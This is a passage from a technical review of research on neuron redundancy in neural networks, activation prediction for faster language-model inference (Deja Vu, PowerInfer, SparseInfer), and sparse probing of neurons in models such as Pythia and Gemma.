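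Two further results support this interpretation. Clones classified the training images almost perfectly, and a linear map could rebuild the full layer's activations from a clone with an R² close to 1. The remaining errors were small and nearly uncorrelated between neurons. Smaller chunks left larger, correlated errors, as one would expect if they had missed whole features.

The critical size, the number of neurons needed for a clone, was about 50 out of 512 for telling odd from even handwritten digits, 100 out of 512 for CIFAR10 and 200 out of 1,024 for CIFAR100. The estimated dimensions of the activity were only 2, 12 and 14, respectively. A clone needs at least as many neurons as the activity has dimensions, but here it needed 8 to 25 times as many.

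Clones appeared only when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and continued until the network made no errors on its training data. ResNet50 did not reach that point on ImageNet. Even with a final layer widened to 8,192 neurons, it misclassified about 8% of its training images, and a random half of the layer's neurons could not recover all the relevant variation.

This result is compatible with the redundancy that Nanda and colleagues found in ResNet50, because the tests differ. Nanda and colleagues refitted the probe and required 90% of the accuracy on a new task, while Doimo and colleagues required a copy of the layer with only random noise missing. A sample can easily pass the first test and fail the second. Language models are probably closer to the ImageNet case, because the next word is rarely certain and a model trained on a large body of text does not predict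 all of it correctly. Their layers therefore probably do not consist of clones, although a probe for an easy property may still need only a few neurons.

### Clusters of correlated neurons in BERT and XLNet

The most detailed early evidence for language models comes from Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*. They studied the base versions of BERT and XLNet, counting each of the 768 entries in a layer's output vector as a neuron. Each model has 9,984 neurons across its embedding layer and 12 transformer layers.

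Dalvi and colleagues grouped similar neurons and kept one random neuron from each group, instead of sampling at random from all neurons. To form the groups, they computed the correlation r between every pair of neurons over about 44,000 tokens and defined the distance between two neurons as 1 − |r|. They then merged the closest groups step by step until the average distance between groups passed a threshold. This procedure, called correlation clustering, needs no labels, so the same reduced set can be used for every task.

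Removing 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's, at a threshold of 0.7, did not lower average accuracy across the tasks tested. That leaves about 1,500 neurons in BERT, roughly two layers' worth, and about 800 in XLNet, roughly one layer's worth.

Much of this redundancy lies between layers, because neighbouring layers share the residual stream. At a stricter threshold of 0.3, about 95% of the groups contained only neurons from the same layer or adjacent ones. Sampling from a single layer will probably save less.

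The 85% figure also does not mean that the remaining neurons can predict the removed ones, because a distance of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.3, at which one neuron explains 9% of another's variance. The removed neurons were unnecessary for the tasks, but much of their activity was probably lost. The result does not show that clustering is better than drawing 1,500 neurons at random.

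Dalvi and colleagues could choose much smaller sets of neurons by using labels. To reach 97% of the full accuracy, they needed 290 of BERT's neurons to tag parts of speech and only 10 to recognise duplicate questions. However, they had first fine-tuned the model on the duplicate-question task, which may have concentrated the relevant information in a few neurons.

### Evidence from newer language models

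The closest recent equivalent is a study of text embeddings, which are single vectors that summarise a whole text for search or classification. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) removed random entries from the embeddings of six text encoders and tested them on 26 tasks. Removing up to half of the entries lowered retrieval and classification performance by less than 10%. They also reject the explanation that the encoders make poor use of the available space.

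Removing more of a vector's entries does more damage. *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita et al., 2026) compares random removal with Matryoshka training, which teaches a model to pack usable information into the first entries of its vector. Matryoshka training had a clear advantage only when a large share of the entries was removed, and random removal started to hurt at about 70%. Nanda and colleagues had found much the same in image models, where the first neurons of a Matryoshka model were better than a random sample only when the sample was very small.

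A random sample is a poor choice for a model with Matryoshka training. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) found that the first entries of three such text encoders grouped texts by fine-grained topic better than a random selection of the same size.

The effect of removing dimensions depends on the task for text as much as for images. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that classification loses the least performance, followed by clustering, while retrieval and similarity judgements lose more. In *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), the encoder gte-Qwen2 kept nearly all of its classification performance down to 256 dimensions, but its retrieval was already worse at 1,024. Its similarity judgements held up as well as classification, so the order is not the same for every model. Neither comparison chose dimensions at random, so both are better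 evidence about the tasks than about random samples.

The closest evidence for neurons inside a generative model comes from *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024), which ranked the 352,256 feed-forward neurons of Llama2-7B by their importance for language tasks, divided them by rank into groups of 64, and built a classifier on each group. Accuracy fell only gradually from the most to the least important groups, and even the least important neurons beat random guessing. This suggests that information about the tasks is spread widely across neurons, but a group of similarly ranked neurons is not a random sample, and beating random guessing is a much lower standard than matching a full layer.

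There seems to be no published test that refits a probe on random neurons from one layer of a current generative language model and compares it with probes on the full layer and on the principal components. Embeddings are an uncertain substitute because they are trained to summarise a whole text in one vector, while a monitor may need to find a property on a single token. It is also unknown how much a random sample loses on rare properties, which are the most worrying case given the uneven losses in image models.

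## Predicting individual activations from other activations

Predicting an unmeasured neuron's activation is usually harder than predicting a label. Other neurons in the same layer can provide only the part of the activation that they share with it. The layer's input, however, determines the activation completely, because a feed-forward neuron is a fixed function of that input.

### Regressing a neuron on its neighbours

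To find which neurons in a layer the others could replace, a researcher can record the activations z of the whole layer and find a matrix A that minimizes the average squared difference between z and the prediction Az. Without a further constraint, the best A predicts every neuron from itself. *Exploiting Non-Linear Redundancy for Neural Model Compression* (Shah, Olivier and Raj, 2020) therefore sets the diagonal of A to zero, so that each row is a linear regression of one neuron on all the others.

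A single matrix inversion solves every regression. If P is the inverse of the layer's covariance matrix, neuron j has the coefficient −Pᵢⱼ/Pᵢᵢ in the prediction of neuron i, and the remaining error has variance 1/Pᵢᵢ. For two neurons with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the diagonal entries of P are 2.78 and the off-diagonal entries are −2.22. These give a coefficient of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.36, the same as the one-predictor formula.

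Shah and colleagues removed the most predictable neurons and transferred their outgoing weights to the rest. For example, suppose neuron 1's activation is about 0.5 times neuron 2's plus 0.3 times neuron 3's, and neuron 1 feeds into the next layer with a weight of 2. Removing neuron 1 and adding 1.0 to neuron 2's weight and 0.6 to neuron 3's leaves the next layer's input almost unchanged.

A high score for every neuron in a group does not mean that the whole group can go. Two identical neurons predict each other perfectly, but removing both loses their information. If J is the set of removed neurons and H the set of retained ones, the correct prediction is

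z_J = (I − A_JJ)⁻¹ A_JH z_H

where A_JJ contains the coefficients between removed neurons and A_JH those from retained to removed ones. With two identical neurons in J, the matrix I − A_JJ has no inverse, so the formula gives no prediction for them.

This worked very well in one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. Shah and colleagues removed a quarter of what remained of the layer 15 times, leaving just over 1% of it, and the next layer's input changed by only 2%.

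Their results for whole networks are harder to interpret. When they started at the top of AlexNet and shrank each layer as far as possible before moving to the next, they removed 97.6% of its parameters on CIFAR10 with the weight transfer and 68.6% without it. But when they shrank all the layers a little at a time, they removed slightly more without the transfer (99.3%) than with it (97.3%). Each of these networks lost 4 to 5 percentage points of accuracy.

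Shah and colleagues retrained the network between cuts, so the surviving neurons could learn to replace the missing ones. These figures therefore don't mean that 99% of the neurons were predictable, and the retraining probably explains why the weight transfer was sometimes unnecessary. Parameter counts also fall faster than neuron counts, since keeping a tenth of the neurons in each of two adjacent layers keeps only a hundredth of the weights between them. AlexNet also had many more parameters than it needed, with 57 million for ten classes.

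### Why part of a neuron's activity is unpredictable

Suppose that every neuron in a layer has variance 1, of which a share c comes from one common signal and the rest is noise that no other neuron shares. The best linear prediction of one neuron from m others has

R² = c × mc / (mc + 1 − c)

With c = 0.5, one neighbour gives an R² of 0.25, ten give 0.45 and a hundred give 0.495. Adding neighbours raises R² by averaging out their noise, but R² can never exceed 0.5 because no neighbour contains any information about the target's own noise.

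Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, used the same fact to explain why masked training can learn useful features. In masked training, a network has to predict hidden parts of an input from the visible parts. Their model has one signal shared by all coordinates of the data, plus independent noise that is stronger in some coordinates than in others. A linear autoencoder compresses the data to one direction r. If Σ is the covariance matrix and each coordinate has a probability ρ of being hidden, the terms that reward a choice of r are

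ordinary reconstruction: rᵀΣr

masked reconstruction: ρ(1 − ρ) rᵀ(Σ − diag Σ)r

In ordinary reconstruction, an autoencoder can reduce its loss by copying a very noisy coordinate, because variance of any kind counts. Masking removes the diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ, which contains each coordinate's own variance, and leaves only the covariances between coordinates. The zero diagonal in Shah and colleagues' regression similarly prevents a neuron from predicting itself.

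Medina Moreira and colleagues proved that masked reconstruction can detect the shared signal with a number of samples proportional to the number of coordinates. For some noise distributions, principal component analysis fails at any fixed ratio of samples to coordinates. This is a reason for researchers choosing which neurons to record to score predictions only on the neurons left out. A score that includes the recorded neurons favors recording noisy ones, because each recorded neuron predicts itself.

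In a language model, the equivalent of this private noise is activity that correlates little with that of neighbouring neurons, such as the activity of a feature with its own neuron. In principle, it could still be computed from the neighbours, because a typical feed-forward layer computes 4d weighted sums from the same d inputs. Any d linearly independent sums determine the other 3d exactly.

The nonlinear function usually breaks this relationship. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a zero output shows only that the neuron's sum was not positive. If 5% of the 4d neurons are active, they provide only 0.2d exact equations for d unknown inputs.

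### How Deja Vu predicts active neurons

Anyone with a layer's input and weights can calculate every neuron's activation exactly. Engineers trying to speed up language models look for a faster way to identify which neurons will be silent, because those neurons' weights don't need to be loaded from memory. Loading weights takes up most of the time when a model generates text one token at a time.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deja Vu*, studied this in OPT, a family of ReLU models with up to 175 billion parameters. They ran each input twice, first to find the attention heads and feed-forward neurons with large outputs and then using only those. The second run gave similar results with about 80% of the heads and 95% of the neurons switched off. To save any time, though, they had to find the active neurons without the first run. Their method for the feed-forward layers has four steps:

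1. Run the full model on 500 random passages of web text, and save each layer's input vectors and neuron activations.
2. Label a neuron "active" on a token if its activation reaches a threshold, and "silent" otherwise.
3. For each layer, train a small two-layer network to predict these labels from the input vector.
4. When the model is in use, calculate only the neurons that the small network selects, with their original weights.

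The small network therefore predicts which neurons matter, not their activations. The model still calculates the selected neurons' values itself.

The predictor must also be fast, because one feed-forward layer of OPT-175B takes only 0.2 milliseconds on eight GPUs. Standard search methods took more than 4 milliseconds to find the neurons whose weights best match an input. Liu and colleagues therefore started each prediction one layer early, feeding layer l's input vector into the predictor for layer l + 1 while layer l was running.

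This works because each layer adds a vector much shorter than the one already in the residual stream, so the stream changes slowly. From the second layer of OPT-175B onwards, the cosine similarity between the vectors at consecutive layers was about 0.99, or an angle of about 8 degrees. If a neuron's weighted sum is strongly positive or negative, it will usually keep its sign after such a small turn. Neurons close to their threshold can switch, as can neurons whose weights point along the change.

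The predictor also needs context. When Liu and colleagues chose neurons using only the original token embeddings, the model lost accuracy even with just 50% of it switched off. With the layer-by-layer predictors, average accuracy across tasks did not fall until they switched off more than 75%. When they switched off 85% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers alone, perplexity on web text, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, rose only from 7.72 to 7.74, whereas choosing the neurons at random severely damaged the model.

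### Why accuracy is a poor measure

Liu and colleagues report that their predictors were over 99% accurate in the early layers and about 93% accurate in the last ones. These numbers are hard to judge without knowing how many neurons were silent. If 85% are silent, a predictor that labels every neuron silent is 85% accurate but finds no active neurons.

Song, Mi and colleagues (2024) found in *PowerInfer* that fewer than 1% of neurons were active in the first 24 layers of OPT-30B, so a useless predictor that always answers "silent" would be more than 99% accurate there. OPT-175B is a different size, but this result is enough to make the 99% figure for its early layers weak evidence on its own that the predictors worked. The small change in perplexity is much better evidence.

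Recall on active neurons is the number to look for. *LLM in a flash* (Alizadeh, Mirzadeh et al., 2023) gives enough information to estimate it for OPT-6.7B. About 97% of the model's feed-forward neurons are inactive on a typical token, and the predictors had 5% false negatives and 7% false positives. The table applies these rates to 10,000 neurons, treating the false negative rate as a share of active neurons and the false positive rate as a share of inactive ones.

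| | Always "silent" | Trained predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Active neurons found, out of 300 | 0 | 285 |
| Silent neurons wrongly selected, out of 9,700 | 0 | 679 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 93% |
| Recall on active neurons | 0% | 95% |
| Precision on active neurons | undefined | 30% |

The trained predictor is far more useful, although its accuracy is lower. It finds 285 active neurons by selecting 964, which is 3.2 times the true number of active neurons. This is close to the threefold over-prediction that Alizadeh and colleagues observed in OPT and Persimmon 8B, while the factor in Phi-2 was about two.

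The predictors are designed to select too many neurons, because wrongly selecting a silent neuron only adds some loading time, while missing an active one changes the output. Alizadeh and colleagues trained them with a loss that balanced active and silent examples, so a predictor could not achieve a low loss by labeling every neuron silent. The active neurons that the predictors missed in OPT-6.7B mostly had activations close to zero, so missing 5% of the active neurons probably lost much less than 5% of the total activity. However, the missed neurons could still include the one that matters to someone studying a rare feature.

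Frequently active neurons can also make a prediction look better than it is. Alizadeh and colleagues paired each neuron with its "closest friend", the neuron most often active at the same time. Whenever a neuron was active, its closest friend was active at least 95% of the time. They hoped to save time by loading the pairs together, but a few very active neurons were the closest friends of almost all the others. If a neuron is active on 95% of tokens anyway, knowing that its partner is active doesn't help predict whether it will be.

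### Comparing the predictors

Later systems changed the predictor's input and how much training it needs. Alizadeh and colleagues used the output of the current layer's attention instead of predicting a layer ahead, which made the predictions more accurate. They also found that some layers need larger predictors. In a version of Falcon 7B converted to ReLU, small predictors lowered accuracy on the reasoning test HellaSwag from 54.2% to 50.7%, while larger ones lowered it only to 53.2%.

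Song and colleagues made the predictors smaller in layers where few neurons are active or where the same neurons account for most activations. Across OPT-30B, 17% of the neurons accounted for 80% of activations. The most active fifth overlapped by more than 90% across different kinds of task. A researcher can often guess that such a "hot" neuron is active without looking at the input, so observing that it is active reveals little about the input. Only the remaining "cold" neurons, which depend more on the input, need a predictor.

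Shin, Yang and Yi (2024), in *SparseInfer*, dispensed with training altogether. They used versions of Llama 2 with ReLU in place of the original activation function. A neuron is active in these models if the sum of its inputs times its weights is positive. Their method looks only at the sign of each product and predicts silence if

α × (number of positive products) < number of negative products

At α = 1, this is a majority vote. It works reasonably well because the inputs and weights are roughly symmetric around zero, so the sum usually has the same sign as most of the products. With a larger α, the method requires more negative products to predict that a neuron will be silent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, which has 5,120 products per neuron, raising α from 1 to 1.03 raises the number required from 2,561 to 2,598.

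With α = 1, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on two reasoning benchmarks fell from 24.6 to 18.2. Using 1.03 in the first 20 layers brought it back to 24.3, while choosing neurons at random reduced it to zero. Precision on silent neurons was above 99% in most layers, but even at 99% precision a predictor can miss a larger share of the active neurons. If 90% of 10,000 neurons are silent and a predictor calls 9,000 silent with 99% precision, it wrongly skips 90 of the 1,000 active neurons, or 9%.

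Which neurons are active also depends on the topic of the text. *CoreInfer* (Wang, Vahidian and colleagues, 2024) chose one set of "core" neurons for a whole passage, the ones most often among the strongest for individual tokens. Extending a 256-token text by 64 tokens changed only 6% of the set, though the set was still changing in texts shorter than about 100 tokens. Texts on different topics had different core neurons. Past tokens can therefore help predict which neurons will be important next, as long as the topic doesn't change.

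Deja Vu's predictors and the sign-counting method can identify most of a layer's active neurons with little computation, but they use the whole vector that enters the layer, which has 12,288 entries in OPT-175B. These results therefore don't show that a few neurons can predict the rest. A researcher who has recorded only 100 of the vector's entries would need to test separately how many active neurons they can predict.

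### Models without exact zeros

These methods work best in ReLU models, where a neuron correctly predicted to be inactive has an activation of exactly zero. *SVDP* (2026) explains that skipping the inactive neurons in a gated ReLU layer leaves the layer's output mathematically unchanged.

Most current language models use something else. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted gated design and gives Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies two numbers calculated from the same input. One of them first passes through the function

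SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

which approaches zero for very negative x but equals zero only at x = 0. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, *Stochastic activations* (2025) measured 94.8% exact zeros with ReLU and 0.0002% with SiLU.

Many SiLU outputs are still small. *Mixture-of-Channels* (2025) reports that about 70% of SiLU inputs in LLaMA-2 are negative and treats the corresponding neurons as effectively suppressed. However, SiLU(−1) is −0.27, which is not negligible, and the neuron's other factor may be large. A predictor therefore has to estimate the size of the activation or of its effect on the output, not only the sign.

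The savings are correspondingly smaller. Song and colleagues count 97% of neurons in OPT-30B as inactive because their activations are zero. For the SwiGLU models LLaMA2-13B and Yi-34B, they instead counted the neurons they could skip with less than a 1% effect on perplexity, and found 43% and 53%. Because the two criteria differ, these percentages are only roughly comparable. Shan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Vortex*, say that skipping small activations reduces computation by 30–50%. They add that the benefit shrinks quickly when a model processes several tokens together, because different tokens need different neurons.

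The problem had already appeared in Deja Vu in 2023. Liu and colleagues switched off only 30% of the feed-forward neurons in BLOOM, which uses a different activation function from OPT.

Some models still use ReLU-type activations. *BitSparse* (2026) measured an average of 92.7% zeros in Nemotron-H-8B, which uses the square of a ReLU. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) found only slightly higher task accuracy with SiLU than with ReLU, so developers may not keep choosing SiLU.

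Engineers can also convert an existing model to a ReLU-type function and retrain it. In tests by Alizadeh and colleagues, a converted Llama 2 scored 39.0 on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 41.8 for the original, and adding the predictors lowered the score to 38.6. That loss may be acceptable to someone who wants a faster model. The method is much less useful for studying the original model, because conversion and retraining change the activations the researcher wanted to predict.

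## Choosing a few neurons with a sparse probe

Someone who wants to detect a particular property can use labelled examples to decide which neurons to record. A sparse probe searches a layer for the k neurons that together best predict the label. Trying every set is rarely practical, since the 2,048 neurons in one layer of Pythia 70M can form about 1.4 billion sets of three. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues compared several faster search methods and looked for over 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

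### Building the labelled data

A sparse probe selects whichever neurons best separate the positive examples from the negative ones, so the result depends heavily on the choice of negatives. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for neurons that respond to politicians. If the negatives are the names of other people, the probe may select a neuron that responds to anything political, including "The Democratic Party". If the negatives are random words, it may select a neuron that responds to people in general, because few random words are names. Including both kinds of negatives in the dataset can rule out both mistakes.

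The dataset for a compound word such as "social security" contained short passages of three kinds: 2,000 that ended with the compound, 4,000 that ended with "social" and a different second word, and 4,000 that ended with "security" after a different first word. The last two kinds are hard negatives, meaning they resemble the positives. A neuron that detects only one of the words would flag all 2,000 positives but also 4,000 negatives, so its precision would be one third.

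The next step is to record the layer's MLP activations on every example, after the nonlinear function. This function acts on each neuron separately, which may make features more likely to align with single neurons. The same reasoning does not apply to individual entries of the residual stream. For labels that apply to a whole passage, such as its language, Gurnee and colleagues averaged each neuron's activations over the passage.

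They then ranked the neurons, kept the top k, and fitted a new logistic regression (a linear probe that converts its weighted sum into a probability) using only those k neurons. They repeated this for every layer and for different values of k, and scored the probes on held-out examples.

The ranking must not use the held-out examples either. Suppose a layer has 16,384 neurons that produce only noise, and a researcher has 50 positive and 50 negative examples. By chance, the average activation of the "best" neuron will differ between the two groups by about 0.8 standard deviations, enough for an apparent AUC of about 0.7. On new examples, its AUC will be 0.5. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids a similar error when it tunes probes on autoencoder latents. It uses cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a probe on part of the training data and scores it on the rest,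 and it selects the latents afresh each time.

### Ways to rank neurons

The simplest rule ranks neurons by the difference between their average activations on positive and negative examples. It is very fast, but it doesn't account for how much a neuron's activations vary within each class. For example, it ranks a neuron with averages 2 apart and a standard deviation of 10 above one with averages 1 apart and a standard deviation of 0.2. If activations within each class follow a bell curve, the first neuron has an AUC of only 0.56, while the second has an AUC above 0.99. The F-statistic corrects for this by dividing the variation between the classes by the variation within them.

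Mutual information measures how much an activation reduces uncertainty about the label. It can detect a neuron whose activation is either very high or very low on German text and in between on English, even if the average is the same for both. A linear probe on that neuron alone can't make much use of this information because it has only one cutoff. Mutual information is also slow to estimate for continuous activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* simplifies the problem by recording only whether each latent is active.

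These rules score neurons one at a time, so they miss neurons that help only in combination. Suppose neuron A's activation is the feature plus an unrelated background signal, and neuron B's activation is the background signal alone. All three rules would rank B last because its activation has the same distribution in both classes, even though subtracting B from A recovers the feature exactly.

A probe fitted to all the neurons at once can find such pairs. L1 regularisation makes most of its weights zero by minimising

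logistic loss + λ Σ|wⱼ|

where wⱼ is the weight of neuron j and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron gets a nonzero weight only if moving that weight away from zero would reduce the loss faster than it increases the penalty. The researcher ranks the neurons by the size of their weights and refits a probe on the top k.

Adaptive thresholding removes neurons gradually. The researcher fits a probe to a large set of neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, refits the probe to them, and repeats. Refitting matters because a neuron's weight depends on which other neurons are in the probe. One run produces probes of many sizes, which is why Gurnee and colleagues used this method to sweep k from 256 down to 1. However, a neuron removed early can never return, even if it would have been useful in a smaller set.

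They fitted these probes with an elastic net, which combines the L1 penalty with a penalty on the squared weights. The added penalty makes it easier for groups of correlated neurons to share the weight. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) had already used the elastic net for this reason. It found that information about verbs was spread over many neurons, and information about interjections over fewer.

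Exact search takes the most computation of the options, but it can prove that no better set of k neurons exists. *Sparse Classification* (Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, 2017) gives an algorithm for this based on cutting planes. The algorithm finds the lowest loss that a probe can reach with one candidate set, then uses the result to calculate a lower bound, called a cut, on the loss for every other set. It next tries the set whose loss could be lowest given all the cuts so far, adds another cut, and repeats until no remaining set could beat the best one found.

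Bertsimas and colleagues solved problems with tens of thousands of examples and variables within minutes. On gene data, their two types of classifier selected 50 and 30 genes and were about as accurate as L1, which selected 171. On synthetic data, the algorithm found exactly the right variables once it had enough examples, but with fewer it was slow and chose the wrong ones. The number of examples needed grows no faster than about k·log(p − k), where p is the number of variables. A later method, *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022), reports substantial speedups for this kind of search.

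### How much the ranking rule matters

Gurnee and colleagues compared most of these rules on the same tasks. The table gives each rule's running time and its average F1 on held-out examples, using the best layer for each combination of model and feature. The comparison did not include adaptive thresholding.

| Ranking rule | F1, k = 1 | F1, k = 4 | F1, k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
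| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 8 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53 |

For choosing a single neuron, the difference of means works as well as any other method. L1 does slightly worse, probably because a neuron's weight in a probe with hundreds of others is a poor guide to how well it works alone. With eight neurons, L1 and exact search beat the difference of means by one to two points, as one would expect if some neurons are useful mainly in combination.

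The comparison probably favors the difference of means. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues used that rule to narrow each layer to 1,024 neurons before applying any of the others, so a neuron like B in the example above might never have been considered. Exact search had only 50 candidates, which can still form 537 million sets of eight, and it often reached its one-minute limit. Exact search's guarantee also applies only to the training loss under a chosen penalty on large weights, and that penalty often has to be high for the search to finish quickly. The table shows that fast rules work well, but not how much better a full exact search would do. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using a fast rule to find promising layers and neurons, then an exact search to refine and check the choice.

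### Different neurons with the same information

If several neurons carry the same information, a sparse probe may choose between them almost arbitrarily. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and the probe needs a total weight of 1. The L1 penalty is the same whether one neuron gets all of the weight or each gets half. Real neurons are never quite identical, but small chance differences in the sample can determine which one the probe chooses. A penalty on squared weights favours splitting the weight between them, because 0.5² + 0.5² is half of 1².

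In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in practice by re-examining an earlier claim that very few neurons are associated with hallucination (a model making up an answer). They asked Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. They then fitted an L1 probe to all 348,160 of the model's feed-forward neurons, using each neuron's share of its layer's output instead of its raw activation.

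The probe used eight neurons for biomedical questions and reached an AUC of 0.97 on held-out examples. For general trivia, it used nine neurons and reached 0.81. For questions that people had typed into a search engine, it used four and reached only 0.63. A few neurons can therefore predict some hallucinations very well. However, this test is easier than real use because it leaves out every question the model gets right only some of the time.

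The choice of neurons was much less reliable than the predictions. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets (using a repeat run for trivia), 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had not selected. Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on five random resamples of each training set. The average overlap between two selections, measured as the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons in the two combined, was between 0.45 and 0.69. An overlap of 0.45 means that two sets of eight neurons share about five. When they replaced the L1 penalty with one on squared weights, at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons were still among the top-ranked ones. No neuron was selected for all three datasets.

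Calling these "the" hallucination neurons would therefore be a mistake. They also had little effect on the model's answers. Silencing the nine trivia neurons lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues list a random same-layer baseline of 48.2%, so much of this small drop may not be specific to the selected neurons.

A researcher who wants a more complete list of neurons can remove the selected ones, search again, and repeat until the probe's score falls. Someone building a detector may not need the complete list, but knowing which neurons could serve as substitutes can still be useful.

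### What the 2023 probes found

In the early layers of the Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues found many single neurons that separated a compound word from its hard negatives almost perfectly. On a wider sample of text, these neurons also fired on many different unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of several neurons together solved this problem. The summed activation of three polysemantic neurons from the same layer was almost always higher on "social security" than on any other token combination the researchers observed.

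The sum works because each neuron fires on a different set of unrelated phrases. If each fires on a random 1% of unrelated phrases, all three fire together on only one in a million. Real neurons won't be this independent, but the principle is the same. Compound words are particularly suitable for superposition because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so two compounds that share a neuron never activate it at the same token.

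This was some of the first direct evidence of superposition in real language models. Polysemantic neurons could also arise because separate feature directions don't line up with individual neurons. To test this explanation, Gurnee and colleagues compared the best single neurons with the best random mixtures of neurons. The single neurons predicted compound words better, so neurons are more than an arbitrary set of axes. The researchers also found unusually large input weights and negative biases in roughly the first quarter of the layers. A neuron with this combination stays inactive unless its inputs closely match its weights, which helps to suppress interference between features. This pattern is only indirect evidence of superposition, since it could have other causes.

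The middle layers contained neurons that seemed dedicated to one context. For example, neuron 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia 1B fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Silencing such a neuron harmed the model's predictions mostly in that context. The effect of silencing a French neuron fell from 8% in the 70M model to 0.2% in the 6.9B model, perhaps because the larger model has 43 times as many neurons and other neurons can serve the same function.

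Even the clearest context neurons had exceptions. The French neuron also fired on French names in other languages, and many code neurons did not fire on comments within code. Gurnee and colleagues therefore did not claim that any neuron was monosemantic. Proving this would have meant ruling out rare triggers across billions of tokens.

Sparse probing did not find a small set of neurons that distinguished true statements from false ones well. Accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that even this probe detected how unexpected a statement was rather than whether it was false. They found neurons that tracked facts about people, such as gender or occupation, but silencing any one of these barely affected the model's ability to classify people.

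Newer models still have informative neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) used sparse probes to compare neurons with the features of transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. They tested both on the 113 classification tasks collected by Kantamneni and colleagues. For all eight transcoders, across models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, the neurons did at least as well overall as the transcoder features.

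Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that how polysemantic a neuron looks depends on which activations a researcher examines. The texts that activated a neuron most strongly were about as coherent as those for a transcoder feature, but texts from across the neuron's full range of activations were noticeably less coherent. Looking only at the top examples can therefore make a neuron seem much simpler than it is.

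### Reading the curve over k

A sweep over k shows how F1 changes with the number of neurons. If F1 is already high at k = 1, one neuron tracks the label well, as with French text. If F1 rises quickly and then flattens, a small group contains most of the usable information. A slow rise over hundreds of neurons, as with true and false statements, suggests that the probe is combining many weakly informative neurons.

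Even a probe on eight random neurons reached an F1 of 0.755, so the curve needs a baseline. For the sweep, Gurnee and colleagues compared the k selected neurons with k random mixtures of all the neurons in the layer.

F1 stops rising once nearly every example is on the correct side of the cutoff, even if more neurons would separate the classes further, so a flat F1 curve does not prove that the remaining neurons are irrelevant. The logistic loss is more informative because it keeps falling as the separation widens. For compound words, the loss fell steadily as k increased, then abruptly stopped falling. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the value of k where it stopped may indicate how many neurons the model uses for the feature.

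On average, probes needed fewer neurons to detect the same feature in larger models, but there were many exceptions. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to read from a few neurons as models grew. Model size made little difference for parts of speech and compound words, and some simple properties of the text were easiest to read in the smallest models.

These exceptions may occur because larger models split broad features into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and capitals used for emphasis in online posts. The best single neuron then detects fewer of the capitalised words, so the curve starts lower even though the model represents the text in more detail.

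### Superposition or composition

When one neuron predicts a label poorly and several predict it well, the feature may be in superposition. The same pattern can also appear if the label is a union of narrower features (this one or that one) or an intersection of broader ones (this one and that one). The table gives a simplified example of each, based on cases that Gurnee and colleagues discuss.

| Arrangement | Example | Typical error of a single neuron | Neurons active on a positive example |
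|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Three polysemantic neurons for "social security" | Fires on unrelated phrases | All three |
| Union | One neuron per sport for "athlete" | Misses athletes in other sports | Usually one |
| Intersection | Neurons for "alive", "female" and "soccer player" | Flags people who meet only one condition | All three |

If five sports are equally common among athletes and each has its own neuron, a probe that flags a name whenever any of its neurons fires will find 20% of athletes if it uses one neuron, 40% if it uses two, and all of them if it uses five. This increase isn't evidence of superposition, because each neuron represents only one sport.

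A researcher can identify a union by checking which neurons are active together. Each athlete should activate only the neuron for their own sport, while "social security" should activate all three of its neurons. This check does not distinguish superposition from an intersection, because all the neurons are active in both cases. Looking at what each neuron responds to in ordinary text helps distinguish the two. A neuron for "alive" should respond to living people of all kinds, while a polysemantic neuron should respond to unrelated phrases.

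Choosing neurons with a sparse probe is hard because the model's features may not match the names people give them. When Gurnee and colleagues looked beyond athletes' names, most of their "athlete" neurons responded to anything related to the athletes' sport. The ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. A single-layer probe will also miss features that the model builds over several layers.

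### What the errors suggest

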